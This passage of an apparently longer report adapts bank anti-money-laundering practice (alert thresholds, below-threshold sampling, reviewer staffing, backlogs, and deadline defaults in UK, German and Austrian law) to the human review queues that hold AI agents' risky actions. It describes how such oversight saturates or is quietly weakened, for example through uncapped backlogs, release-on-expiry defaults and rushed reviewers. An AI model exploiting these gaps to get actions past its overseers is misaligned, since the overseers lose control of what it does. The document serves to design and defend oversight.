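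The SEC does not explain why the firms left the threshold alone for so long. In its 2024 order, the OCC found a "systemic failure" by Bank of America to set appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into cases, and too few resources devoted to investigating cases. The OCC did not say in the order that one caused the other, so the evidence that staffing drove the threshold is much weaker here than for U.S. Bank.

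ING, a Dutch bank, also capped its alerts but did not sample what the caps left out. *Investigation Houston* (2020), an English text of the Dutch prosecutors' findings, describes settings that stopped checks for certain signs of laundering once those checks had produced a set number of alerts that day. The limit was three for several categories. ING based the limits largely on how many alerts its staff could investigate, and one internal recommendation was to cut the "(over)abundance of alerts" to reduce the workload.

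The caps made ING's ranking of alerts very important, but the ranking was poor. It compared each transaction with the account's usual activity in percentage terms and ignored the amount. A payment of €10,000 from an account that normally moved €100 therefore ranked above a payment of €99 million from one that normally moved €1 million. With only three places a day, the larger payment might never reach an investigator.

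ING admitted in a memo that it had monitored only "the tip of the iceberg" for years without sampling the rest. Prosecutors concluded that the bank could no longer work out how many signs of laundering it had missed. ING paid €775 million to settle the case, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018).

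### A below-threshold test for held actions

An operator of AI agents can adapt the banks' test as follows.

1. Record a score for every action, including those that run without review, and save the request as a reviewer would have seen it at the time.
2. Divide the actions into bands by score. Include at least one band above the threshold for comparison, and put actions released by an exemption in a band of their own.
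3. Before anyone reviews the sample, write down what result will move the threshold, who will move it and by what date.
4. Draw a random sample from each band and mix the samples together.
5. Hide the scores, the bands and what happened after each action, and have reviewers decide each item as if it were still waiting.
6. Calculate the yield in each band and apply the rule from step 3.

Reviewers who know that an item scored low will expect it to be harmless, and those who know that nobody complained about it will be more inclined to approve it. The sampled items must be copies, so that approving an old payment can't send it a second time.

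For actions that could cause large losses, the operator can instead hold a small random sample of the low-scoring ones for review before they run. This delays some harmless work, but reviewers can stop any harm they spot.

The table gives an invented example in which the threshold is 60. The operator considers a missed harmful action 50 times as bad as a false alert, which makes the break-even yield about 2%. The operator has decided in advance to start holding actions in a band if the whole likely range of the band's yield is above 2%, and to stop holding them if the whole range is below 2%.

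| Score | Actions per week | Sampled | Refused or corrected | Yield (likely range) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 400 | 300 | 36 | 12% (9–16%) | Keep holding |
| 60–79 | 1,200 | 300 | 3 | 1% (0.2–2.9%) | Keep holding, sample more |
| 50–59 | 2,000 | 300 | 15 | 5% (2.8–8.1%) | Start holding |
| 40–49 | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 0% (0–1%) | Keep releasing |

About 100 actions a week in the 50–59 band probably need refusing or correcting, and all of them currently run. Holding the whole band would raise the workload from 1,600 reviews a week to 3,600. But the yield is higher in this band than in the band above, as it was at Merrill, so the operator should first look at what the 15 bad actions have in common. If 12 of them changed a supplier's bank details, a rule that holds all such changes would catch most of the bad actions with far fewer reviews.

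The test can also justify less review. If a larger sample showed that the 60–79 band was clearly below 2%, the operator could release those 1,200 actions and move the reviewers' time to the band below. This differs from cutting the queue to fit the staff, because the operator has first sampled the actions it will stop reviewing.

U.S. Bank and Merrill had results like those in the 50–59 band and did not act on them for years. Writing the rule down first makes ignoring the result a visible decision, though it does not force anyone to follow the rule. The rule should cover what happens if there are too few reviewers, because that was when U.S. Bank gave up testing. The OCC's order on Bank of America required periodic testing and a documented method for setting and adjusting thresholds, including when the bank enters a new line of business. The equivalent for an agent would be a new test whenever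 it gets a new tool, kind of task or underlying model.

Below-threshold tests work less well when harm is very rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day, the rule released 2 harmful ones. Suppose one of the two was among the 1,000 released actions with the highest scores. Reviewers would need to read about 1,000 actions from that band to expect to find a harmful one, compared with nearly 50,000 in a random sample of all released actions. Even so, a sample of 300 from the band would find nothing about three times in four.

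The test can therefore expose a badly wrong threshold, such as U.S. Bank's, but it is poor for fine adjustment. When a mistake would be very costly, the test cannot determine where to set the threshold. To establish that fewer than 1 in 8,000 payments in a score band are harmful, reviewers would have to check about 24,000 without finding a harmful one. In such cases, it may be simpler to hold every payment to a new supplier, regardless of score.

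### The argument that capacity should affect the threshold

Turan argues that sending reviewers more actions can make an agent system less safe, because tired reviewers approve actions they should refuse. If so, the best threshold depends on how many actions reviewers can handle.

In Turan's model, a reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of items exceeds the reviewer's capacity. Each further item lowers the chance of stopping a harmful action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 50% chance of stopping a harmful action at the 50th item and a 20% chance at the 65th.

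Suppose this reviewer receives 100 actions, 10 of them harmful and spread evenly through the queue. On average, the reviewer stops about 5.6 of the 10. Now suppose the operator raises the threshold and holds only the 50 riskiest actions, which include 9 of the harmful ones. The reviewer then stops about 7.8 of the 10, even though one harmful action runs without review.

Turan applied the model to his 125 actions and varied the share that the hold rule sent to the reviewer:

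| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to hold | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 items | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 items | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row of the table, holding all actions is worse than holding about two-thirds of them. The table also strongly supports adding reviewers. Choosing the best threshold cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through by 13 to 17 percentage points, while raising review capacity from 10 items to 50 cuts it by 34 points even with the best threshold already in place. The best share to hold hardly changes with capacity. At a capacity of 10, more than half the dangerous actions get through at any threshold.

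These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and he says the finding follows directly from that assumption. The exact percentages also depend on his small and deliberately difficult set of actions. Real reviewers might tire more slowly, or recover after a break. They also make mistakes when fresh, which the model leaves out.

The result also depends on the order of review. In the example with 100 actions, if the operator holds all of them but the reviewer takes the riskier 50 first, the reviewer stops the same 7.8 harmful actions as before and has a small chance of stopping the last one, for a total of about 8.1. Under Turan's assumptions, holding more actions lets more harm through only when the extra items come before riskier ones, because low-risk items at the end of the queue don't affect earlier reviews. Asynchronous review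 makes it easier to put the riskiest items first, though new ones keep arriving and the harmless actions at the end wait longest.

The bank cases do not refute Turan, because U.S. Bank never tried sending its 30 or so investigators everything above a risk-based threshold. The system at ABN AMRO, another Dutch bank, persistently produced more alerts than the staff could handle, and the bank fell short both in assessing alerts and in reporting unusual transactions promptly, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021). If U.S. Bank had removed its caps without hiring more investigators, it might have had the same trouble.

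Turan is right that an operator cannot ignore review capacity, but his model treats it as fixed. U.S. Bank's capacity depended on its budget, and managers had test results showing how much suspicious activity they were missing. A temporary cap can be reasonable while an operator hires and trains reviewers, if below-threshold tests continue and the cap expires on a set date unless someone renews it. U.S. Bank's caps had no expiry date, and the bank stopped the tests.

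### Slowing or refusing actions that nobody can review

An operator of agents can also reduce the number of risky actions. Banks can do this only crudely, by withdrawing a service, because they cannot ask customers to wait until an investigator is free. For five years, U.S. Bank let non-customers send money through Western Union at its branches and did not monitor those transfers automatically. In July 2014 it began requiring all such transfers to go through a customer's account.

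AI agents are easier to slow down than bank transactions. In the earlier example, the hold rule stopped about 1,018 actions a day. If reviewers can handle only 400, the operator could run the agents at about 39% of their normal pace without changing the threshold. It would usually be less disruptive to restrict only the types of action that are held most often. If 700 of the held actions are changes to supplier records, the operator can remove the agents' permission to make them and have employees make any that are necessary. That leaves about 318 held actions a day, which the reviewers can handle.

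Refusing a harmless action also loses the value of the work it would have done, k. When no reviewer is available, refusing is better than releasing if the expected loss from harm, p × L, is greater than the expected loss from blocking harmless work, which is about k when harm is rare. A payment with a 1.8% chance of causing a $40,000 loss has an expected loss of $720, so the operator should refuse it unless stopping a legitimate payment would lose more than that. An email with the same chance of causing $100 of damage has an expected loss of $1.80 and can probably go out. A shortage of reviewers can therefore justify releasing some actions that would otherwise deserve a review, but the operator should choose them by their expected loss, not their position in a ranking.

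Slowing agents makes the shortage of reviewers obvious, because the people waiting for the work will complain. At U.S. Bank, the shortage mostly produced alerts that no one saw, and the staff who knew about it had to argue from samples and memos. But complaints about delays will also create pressure to raise the threshold, and the harm from a higher threshold is much harder to notice than the delays, so the person responsible for the agents' output should not be able to raise it alone. Similarly, under the FFIEC manual, changes to banks' monitoring systems should generally need approval from the compliance officer or senior management.

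## Staffing the queue and clearing a backlog

A queue stays short only if reviewers can finish items faster than new ones arrive. In the example used so far, the hold rule stops 1,018 actions a day. If a review takes 6 minutes and each person reviews for 6 hours a day, one person handles 60 actions a day. Seventeen people can therefore handle 1,020, but in practice seventeen is too few.

### How many reviewers are enough

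The *arrival rate* is the number of items that come in each day, and *capacity* is the number the reviewers can finish each day. *Utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by capacity. With 17 reviewers, utilisation is 1,018 / 1,020, or 99.8%.

Above 100%, the backlog grows without limit. Sixteen reviewers can handle 960 actions a day, so 58 are left over each day. After a week the backlog is 290 actions, which is less than two hours' work for the team, and managers may not notice it. After 60 working days it is 3,480, and if reviewers take the oldest actions first, a new one waits about 3.6 days. If the operator then increases the team to 20, it can review 182 more actions a day than arrive and clear the backlog in about 19 days.

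Waits also occur below 100%, because actions arrive in bursts and some take much longer to check than others. During a quiet hour, reviewers can't get ahead by checking actions that haven't arrived yet. During a busy one, a queue builds up that they can reduce only with spare time, and near full capacity they have almost none. For one reviewer, if actions arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is:

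wait = t × u / (1 − u)

Here t is the average length of a review and u is utilisation. With 6-minute reviews, the wait is 6 minutes at 50% utilisation, 54 minutes at 90% and nearly 10 hours at 99%.

A team that shares one queue does better, because whoever is free takes the next action. The table applies the standard formula for shared queues, known as Erlang C, to the 1,018 actions a day under the same assumptions:

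| Reviewers | Capacity per day | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 960 | 106% | Keeps growing |
| 17 | 1,020 | 99.8% | About 3 hours |
| 18 | 1,080 | 94% | About 4 minutes |
| 20 | 1,200 | 85% | Under 1 minute |

The three-hour figure is a very long-run average, and the actual wait could differ greatly from it for months at a time. For example, if one of the 17 reviewers is ill for a day, 58 actions carry over to the next day. The full team can do only two more reviews a day than it needs to, so it takes 29 working days to catch up. A team of 18 would clear the same backlog in one day.

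Small teams need more spare capacity than large ones. At 85% utilisation, the average wait is 34 minutes with one reviewer and less than a minute with a team of 20.

At $5 a review, a reviewer costs $300 a day, so the slack from having 20 reviewers instead of 17 costs $900 a day, or about 88 cents per held action. The operator also has to allow for absences. If each person is away on 40 of the year's 260 weekdays, keeping 20 at work takes about 24 employees.

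The table assumes that agents and reviewers work the same hours. If the agents run around the clock and the reviewers work one eight-hour shift, about 680 actions will be waiting each morning. Hiring more day-shift reviewers would clear them sooner, but would not shorten the overnight wait.

*Little's law*, named after the operations researcher John Little, connects the length of a queue to the time items spend in it:

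average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

The law holds for any order of review and any pattern of arrivals, provided the queue isn't steadily growing or shrinking. If 1,018 actions arrive each day and an average of 500 are waiting, the average wait is about half a working day. A manager can use this to check the wait a team reports. An average wait of ten minutes would mean only about 28 actions waiting. If the screen usually shows 500, the reported average probably leaves out the actions that nobody has reviewed yet.

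### What steady growth does

Now suppose the operator keeps 20 reviewers while the number of held actions grows by 5% a month. With 21 working days in each month, the first year looks like this:

| Month | Held actions per day | Backlog at month's end | Wait for a new action | Reviewers needed for 85% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,018 | None | Under 1 minute | 20 |
| 4 | 1,178 | Little or none | Minutes | 24 |
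| 6 | 1,299 | 2,900 | 2.4 days | 26 |
| 9 | 1,504 | 17,600 | 15 days | 30 |
| 12 | 1,741 | 46,500 | 39 days | 35 |

Nothing appears wrong for four months. By the time the backlog is obvious, hiring only enough reviewers for the current workload won't clear it. If growth stopped at the end of the year and the operator increased the team to 35, clearing the 46,500 actions would still take about 130 working days. An operator that needs three months to hire and train a reviewer would have to start hiring in the first month, when the queue is almost empty.

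Growth can also ruin a plan for clearing a backlog. Eighteen reviewers would clear the earlier backlog of 3,480 actions in about 56 working days if arrivals stayed at 1,018 a day. With 5% monthly growth they would never clear it, because by the third month more actions would arrive each day than they could review.

Companies can add agents much faster than they can train people to review them. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine in systems of several agents is "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene." The number of held actions can also rise suddenly because the hold rule changed, even if the agents are behaving as before.

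### Firms that outgrew their reviewers

Both kinds of increase affected Block, the company that runs the payment app Cash App. Its backlog of transaction monitoring alerts rose from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* with Block (2025). The department attributed this partly to Block's failure to predict how Cash App's new customers would affect alert volumes and staffing needs. Block had also introduced new monitoring tools, which generated more alerts. It could have estimated the extra work beforehand by running the tools on past transactions and counting the alerts.

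Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to file a SAR. Between February 2021 and September 2022, case investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, and reports were filed an average of 129 days after it. Some reports came more than a year after the alert. The department concluded that the delays had let potentially illicit activity continue on Block's platforms. Block paid a $40 million penalty, which also covered other failings, including weak identity checks and cybersecurity. When the penalty was announced, the department's head said that compliance "must keep pace with company growth or expansion", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App’s Anti-Money Laundering Failures*.

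The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had a similar problem, with more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by late 2021, according to White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, a law firm's summary of the department's order. The department again found that the company had failed to predict or manage the rising number of alerts and had too few compliance staff. Coinbase had known of weaknesses in its compliance programme since 2018. It filed some SARs more than six months after discovering the suspicious activity. In January 2023 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend at least another $50 million on compliance. The overdue work also included closer background checks on at least 14,000 customers whose risk called for them, according to Willkie (2023), another law firm.

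A backlog can also come from years of understaffing. In September 2023, three regulators fined Shinhan Bank America, the US subsidiary of a Korean bank, a total of $25 million. They found that its anti-money-laundering department was chronically understaffed, which contributed to a large backlog of alerts and to late SARs, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*. The bank filed several hundred reports an average of about 119 days late, and its analysts lacked the training and experience to justify their decisions on alerts, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Issues a $15 Million Civil Penalty Against Shinhan Bank America* (2023). The 119 days are not comparable with Block's 129, because Shinhan's delay was measured from the legal filing deadline and Block's from the alert. FinCEN noted that Shinhan had known about its deficiencies since 2015. The bank was under a regulator's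 order by 2017 but still did not have enough staff.

In October 2026 the OCC fined American Express's national bank $350 million. It cited inadequate resources, including staff without enough expertise, and said the bank had failed to identify and report about $13 billion of suspected money laundering through trade over the past decade, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). The company neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to BNN Bloomberg's *American Express fined US$350M for insufficient anti-money laundering program* (2026). The OCC criticised the bank for concentrating on the risks of its small range of deposit accounts and paying too little attention to its much larger card business, but it did not report a backlog. A company can therefore have too few qualified people where it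 needs them even if its queue is not long.

### What the checks on Coinbase's contractors found

Coinbase planned to clear its backlog by the end of February 2022. It hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" what remained, according to JD Supra. Coinbase gave them too little training, did not properly track who had completed it, and had no adequate system for auditing their work.

In March 2022, Coinbase's own quality review found problems with some of the contractors' decisions, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase*. Coinbase then hired an audit firm to check three contractors who had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. The firm reported in July that more than half of those alerts had failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled, and another on 73% of a sample of one kind of alert. Coinbase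 had to review thousands of alerts again.

An agreement from February required Coinbase to report the problems as they arose, but it didn't tell the regulator about them until July. For several months, the regulator may have believed the company was making much more progress than it was.

The three audited contractors had handled most of the backlog, and more than 36,500 of the alerts they cleared had not received an acceptable review. Coinbase ordered the audit after finding problems, so it may have picked the worst contractors, and the results don't establish that half of all the contractors' work was bad. A failed check also doesn't mean the alert concerned a crime, because a reviewer can reach the right answer and document it badly.

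The "contractors" may include firms as well as individuals. Three individuals would each have had to clear over 24,000 alerts. At 60 a day, that would take about 400 working days, but the audit firm reported only about seven months after the end of 2021. If they were individuals, their speed alone should have raised concerns.

Coinbase could have exposed the problem early by checking each contractor's first 20 alerts before assigning any more. If half of a contractor's decisions are bad, a random sample of 20 will contain at least five bad ones more than 99% of the time.

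Early checks matter more for held actions, because a second review cannot undo a payment. At the example's yield, a backlog of 3,480 actions contains about 62 harmful ones. If rushed contractors stop only half of them, about 31 will run. An operator should have new contractors review copies of past actions until their decisions are reliable, before giving them live ones.

Training contractors also takes time from the existing team. Suppose 4 of the 16 reviewers spend a week training 20 contractors. The backlog grows from 3,480 to about 4,970 in that week, partly because the team was already falling behind. If the contractors then work as fast and as well as the regular reviewers, the combined team clears the backlog in four or five days. Contractors can therefore clear a backlog quickly, but this depends on the quality of their work, which was poor at Coinbase.

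### Other ways of clearing a backlog

Overtime is the quickest way to add capacity, because the reviewers already know the work. An extra hour a day from each of the 16 reviewers adds 160 reviews a day, enough to cover the daily shortfall of 58 and clear the backlog of 3,480 actions in about 34 working days. Overtime requires extra pay, and reviewers will probably make more mistakes late in the day. When it ends, the team starts falling behind again, so overtime suits a temporary increase in work, such as the end of a financial year, better than a permanent shortage of reviewers.

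Reviewers can also close the gap by spending less time on each review, even if nobody has decided that they should. The 16 reviewers would keep up with new arrivals if each review took about 20 seconds less, and a manager who saw that the queue had stopped growing might not look into the reason.

Another option is to decide many actions at once. Releasing all 3,480 would let about 62 harmful actions run. Refusing all of them would block about 3,418 harmless ones, and many would soon return to the queue as new requests.

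Some bulk decisions are reasonable. After several days, a backlog may contain duplicate requests and payments that an employee has since made by hand. The operator can refuse these as a group after checking a sample to confirm that the group contains nothing else. Sorting and sampling take time, and someone will occasionally have to resubmit a request.

Raising the threshold for holding actions means fewer reach the reviewers. To clear the backlog in 20 working days, the 16 reviewers would have to receive 232 fewer actions a day, or 23% of those now held. If 1% of the actions no longer held were harmful, two or three harmful actions a day would run without review. Like any temporary cap based on staffing, the higher threshold needs tests of the actions below it and a fixed end date.

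If reviews all take about the same time, changing their order doesn't clear a backlog, only changes which actions wait. If the 16 reviewers take the newest first, they decide most actions quickly but leave 58 a day behind. The average wait for completed reviews is short, even though the oldest request has been waiting for 60 days. Taking the oldest first spreads the delay evenly, but by then every action waits more than three days, and some will no longer be useful when a reviewer reaches them.

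Banks have good reason to review the riskiest alerts first, because a customer who is laundering money can continue while the alert waits. An agent's held action can't do damage while it waits, but the delay may hold up legitimate work. A payroll run due today may be less risky than a proposed database deletion and still be much more urgent. If held actions don't run automatically when the time limit for review expires, an operator should generally start with those where delay would do the most harm for each minute of review they need.

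Risk still matters in deciding who reviews an action and when. If tired reviewers miss more, as Turan assumes, the operator should send the most dangerous actions to people who have just started their shift. But always reviewing the riskiest actions first would leave the 58 lowest-scoring actions each day unreviewed for as long as the shortage lasted. It also depends on a good risk score, and ING's ranking of alerts was not good. Reserving a tenth of each day's reviews for the oldest actions would keep any action from waiting indefinitely just because of a low score, but it would delay others while the team is short of people.

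### Pausing agents when the queue is too old

An operator can also slow the agents before the backlog grows large. Suppose the operator wants no held action to wait more than half a working day. Sixteen reviewers can finish 480 actions in that time, so the limit is 480 waiting actions. The system could start slowing the agents at 240, stop them from starting certain tasks at 480, and let them resume those tasks when the backlog falls below 120. The gap between 480 and 120 keeps the agents from stopping and restarting every few minutes.

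An operator can spot a backlog sooner by counting the actions waiting than by checking the age of the oldest one. If 600 actions arrive in ten minutes, the oldest is only ten minutes old, but the last will wait more than half a day. The operator should still watch the oldest action's age, since reviewers may be skipping a few difficult requests while the total remains small. The limit also has to change with staffing, because half a day's capacity is 360 actions if only 12 reviewers are at work.

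Stopping new tasks is usually safer than interrupting running ones. An agent that stops halfway through a task might have placed an order without paying for it, or changed only one of two records that are supposed to match. Running tasks will keep adding held actions after the pause begins, so the operator should pause new tasks somewhat before the queue reaches its true limit. Agents can still start tasks that rarely lead to a hold.

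Slowing the agents delays or loses some work, but the effect is small in the original example. With 16 reviewers, the agents would have to run at about 94% of their normal pace to keep the backlog from growing. That reduction would avoid the 3.6-day wait that every held action would otherwise face by the sixtieth day. More work is delayed or lost if the operator keeps adding agents without adding reviewers. In the twelfth month of the growth example, 20 reviewers could support only 69% of the agents' normal pace.

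The prospect of a pause also puts pressure on reviewers, who might approve actions more quickly when the queue gets long so that their colleagues' work doesn't stop. The operator can watch for this by comparing review times and refusal rates on quiet days with those when the queue is near the limit.

### Reserve staff and limits on growth

Reserve reviewers are employees who normally do other work but are trained to help when the queue grows. Four of them can add 240 reviews a day, enough to handle an increase of about 24% or to replace four absent colleagues. They cost less than four permanent reviewers, but their usual work stops when they are called in. They also need practice, and if each of the four reviews actions one day a month, the company gives up four days of other work a month.

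A reserve can fail when one event adds work to both the queue and the reserves' regular jobs. If the reserves are accountants and the queue fills with payments at the end of the financial year, their own department will need them at the same time. It is better to choose at least some reserves from departments with different busy periods. A reserve is also a poor answer to steady growth in the queue, because its members would be needed every day.

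To handle steady growth, the operator can require enough review capacity to be in place before it expands the use of agents. Suppose a new purchasing agent is likely to produce 150 held actions a day. At 85% utilisation a reviewer handles about 51, so the operator needs three more reviewers. The agent starts work only when all three have finished training. The same requirement would apply before the operator gives an existing agent a new tool or changes the hold rule in a way that would stop more actions.

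This delays the benefit of the new agent, perhaps by months if the company has to hire people. It also relies on a forecast, and Block and Coinbase both forecast badly. The operator can reduce the error by starting the agent on a tenth of the intended work and counting its held actions. If the trial produces 25 a day, the full workload will probably produce about 250, and the agent will need five reviewers instead of three. This estimate may still be wrong if the first tasks are unusually simple.

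Improving the hold rule may be cheaper than hiring. With the tenfold cut in false flags described earlier, three reviewers could comfortably handle the 118 actions still held each day. But the operator would have to develop and test the improved rule, and may find that no available rule is that accurate. Until tests confirm the improvement, the operator should plan its staffing around its current rule.

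## Deciding what happens when nobody reviews in time

Even a well-staffed queue will sometimes leave an action waiting longer than it usefully can. The operator therefore needs a time limit for each type of held action and a *default*, which is what happens if the limit passes before a reviewer decides. There are four main choices:

| Default | Effect on safety | Effect on the work | Effect on reviewers |
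|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Harmful actions run | Continues after a delay | They can avoid a hard decision, and the action runs anyway |
| Refuse | Harmful actions stay blocked | Harmless work is lost or comes back as a new request | They can avoid blame by letting hard requests expire |
| Escalate to someone else | Depends on the second reviewer | A further delay | They can pass hard requests upward until managers are overloaded |
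| Keep waiting | Harmful actions stay blocked for now | May stall indefinitely | They have no reason to take a hard request today |

The earlier team of 16 reviewers receives 58 more actions a day than it can check. If expired actions run, about 58 run unreviewed each day, and on average one of them is harmful. If the system refuses expired actions, it blocks the harmful one along with about 57 harmless ones. If half the refused requests come back the next day, they add to the new arrivals, and the number expiring rises until it settles at 116 a day. If all of them come back, the number keeps growing, much as the backlog would if nothing expired.

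Escalation only postpones the choice, because the second reviewer may not answer either. It needs one of the other three defaults behind it.

### How silence counts as consent in the UK

Most bank alerts concern money that has already moved, but under UK law some transactions wait for a decision. A bank that suspects a customer's money comes from crime may commit an offence by moving it, so it can first ask the National Crime Agency for a *defence against money laundering*, in effect permission to go ahead.

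Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the agency has seven working days to refuse, starting on the first working day after the request. If the bank hears nothing in that time, it has consent. A refusal starts a freeze of 31 calendar days from the day the bank receives the refusal. When the freeze ends, the bank has consent unless a court has extended the freeze. During the freeze, investigators can also get a separate court order against the money. A 2017 Act made extensions possible, for up to 186 more days, which Allen & Overy's *Courts can side step consent regime under POCA but not often* describes as a potential six-fold increase.

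If a bank sent a request on Monday 2 March 2026, for example, the seven working days would end on Wednesday 11 March. A refusal received that day would freeze the money until the end of 10 April, so the customer could wait more than five weeks before any court was involved.

The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* records 57,081 requests in the year to March 2024. The agency expressly granted 10,419 (18%) and refused 2,881 (5%). The other 43,781 had neither outcome. Many of these probably went ahead because the agency did not reply in time, but it does not count those cases separately and may have closed some requests as incomplete.

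The average decision took 3.11 days that year and 2.8 days the next, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Yet in Hansard's *Draft Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025), the security minister told a parliamentary committee that customers must often wait seven days. Both statements could be true if the average leaves out requests that never got an answer. An operator who reports average review time should check whether it also leaves out expired requests, since those waited the longest.

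Refusals rose by 44% between 2022–23 and 2023–24, from 1,995 to 2,881, but nearly all of the increase was in requests the agency later granted, which rose from 72 to 906. Excluding those, refusals rose from 1,923 to 1,975. The agency took the 44% rise as a sign that firms were sending better requests, but it also explains that investigators were making more use of the 31-day freeze to continue their inquiries.

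If a held transaction goes through by default when the deadline passes, a reviewer who needs another week has to refuse it. In an agent queue with the same default, many recorded refusals would mean only that the reviewer needed more time. Reviewers need a separate way to extend the deadline, perhaps once per request and with a written reason.

### Cutting the number of requests

The UK has twice raised the amount below which a bank can operate a customer's account without asking for a defence, from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023 and to £3,000 on 31 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025). Requests peaked at about 105,000 in the year to March 2021, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. They fell from 74,431 in 2022–23 to 57,081 in 2023–24,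 which the agency attributes partly to the first increase. In 2024–25, the last full year before the second increase, there were 57,666 requests, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026).

Before the second increase, the government could check what it would lose by making it. In 2024 firms sent about 23,000 requests for transactions between £1,000 and £3,000, roughly 40% of a year's total. The agency refused 182 of them, or 0.8%, and those refusals accounted for 0.1% of the value of assets denied to suspects that year. (An opposition member of the committee misquoted this as 0.1% of transactions refused.) The agency may have looked less closely at small sums, so 0.8% could understate how many were criminal. Even so, most of the money is in a few large requests. The Paypers reports that a single request accounted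 for more than £103 million of the record £383 million denied in 2024–25.

Firms must still report a suspicious transaction below £3,000, but they no longer have to wait before processing it. The change resembles moving an agent's action from AWS's approval tier to the tier where the action runs and an operator gets a notice. This is a better way to shorten a queue than letting requests expire, which releases whichever ones the reviewers did not reach, because the government chose which transactions to stop holding and had refusal rates to support its choice.

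### What the wait costs customers

A customer whose payment is held usually can't find out why, because a bank that explains may commit an offence by tipping off a suspect. In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed that the bank's delays to four payments in 2006 and 2007 had led to losses of more than $300 million, after authorities in Zimbabwe learned of the bank's suspicion and seized his investments. The High Court rejected his claim in 2012, so he had to bear any losses from the delays himself, even though nobody had shown that the money was criminal.

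Customers can rarely get a court to shorten the wait. The Court of Appeal has held that courts should not intervene during the seven working days or the 31-day freeze, according to *Money laundering*, an article on the ruling. Allen & Overy, a law firm, advises that banks are right to be cautious, because the risk of criminal liability will usually outweigh the commercial damage. But much of the harm from the delay falls on the customer. Reviewers of agents' actions may have a similar incentive to hold doubtful actions if managers blame them for harmful releases but never ask about harmless work that expired.

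In 2007 the Court of Appeal ruled that the National Crime Agency's predecessor had to keep each refusal under review and give consent once it no longer had a good reason to withhold it, according to New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007). But freezes may be getting longer. Investigators applied 151 times to extend them in 2024–25, twice as many as the year before, according to The Paypers.

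### Three working days in Germany, one in Austria

A German bank that reports a transaction may carry it out after the third working day following the report, unless a prosecutor or the country's *financial intelligence unit* (FIU) has forbidden it. The FIU is the national office that receives banks' reports, like FinCEN in the United States. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, described this rule in 2024. The bank can go ahead sooner if the FIU or the prosecutor agrees (Hasan, 2023, *Kostentragungspflicht einer Bank gem. § 91a Abs. 1 ZPO nach unrechtmäßiger Kontosperre*). If a bank reports a payment on a Monday, in a week with no public holidays, and hears nothing, it can make the payment on Friday.

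The German FIU has had trouble keeping up with the reports it receives. In late 2022, German media reported that more than 100,000 were waiting unprocessed. In 2025 the FIU received 374,693 reports, 41% more than the year before, but passed 24% fewer analyses to other authorities, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026). The FIU attributes the fall to concentrating on riskier cases. PayTechLaw notes that the FIU's own annual report has no information on delays or capacity limits, so outsiders cannot tell from it how large the backlog is now.

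In 2025, the FIU very rarely used its power to stop a payment. It forbade transactions in 106 cases, 55 of which began with information from foreign authorities. Dividing 106 by the 374,693 reports would not give a refusal rate, because many of the reports concerned payments that had already gone through.

A backlog at the FIU does not by itself extend a customer's wait beyond the third working day, so customers have little reason to complain about it. It mainly means that more payments go ahead unexamined. If an operator lets agents' held actions run by default when the review period ends, a shortage of reviewers will be just as hard to notice. The operator should count actions that ran this way as part of the backlog.

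German courts have disagreed about what a bank must do after the three days. Taylor Wessing's *Bank not liable for legal costs in money laundering suspicion case* (2025) interprets one ruling as requiring banks to process the transaction even if they are still suspicious. In 2023, the Regional Court of Berlin did not treat the three days as a hard deadline, but it held that suspicion alone could not justify withholding a customer's money for months when no authority had intervened. It ordered the bank to pay the costs of the case. A default can therefore fail if the people running the queue are afraid to apply it.

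When in doubt, an Austrian bank may accept an incoming payment but must not carry out an outgoing one, according to the text of the law on JUSLINE, a legal database. The bank can ask the Austrian FIU for a decision and may proceed if it hears nothing by the end of the next banking day. The authorities can still freeze money that has arrived at the bank, but money that has left may be beyond recovery. Agent operators can likewise ask whether they could still undo an action the next day.

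### Sanctions and fraud holds

In sanctions screening, banks never release a held payment just because nobody has reviewed it in time. Software compares the names on each payment with government lists of people and companies that the bank may not deal with. A possible match stops the payment until an employee has established whether the two names belong to the same person or company. A US bank that pays someone on a list can face a penalty even if it did not know, so it has good reason to keep waiting. The delays most hurt people who share a name with someone on a list.

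Instant payments in euros must arrive within ten seconds, so they can't wait for a reviewer. Under EU rules that took effect in 2025, banks offering them check their own customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, rather than checking the payer and payee during each payment. An operator could similarly have a person verify a supplier's bank details when an agent adds the supplier, so that routine payments to that account don't have to wait for review. Any change to the details would need a new check.

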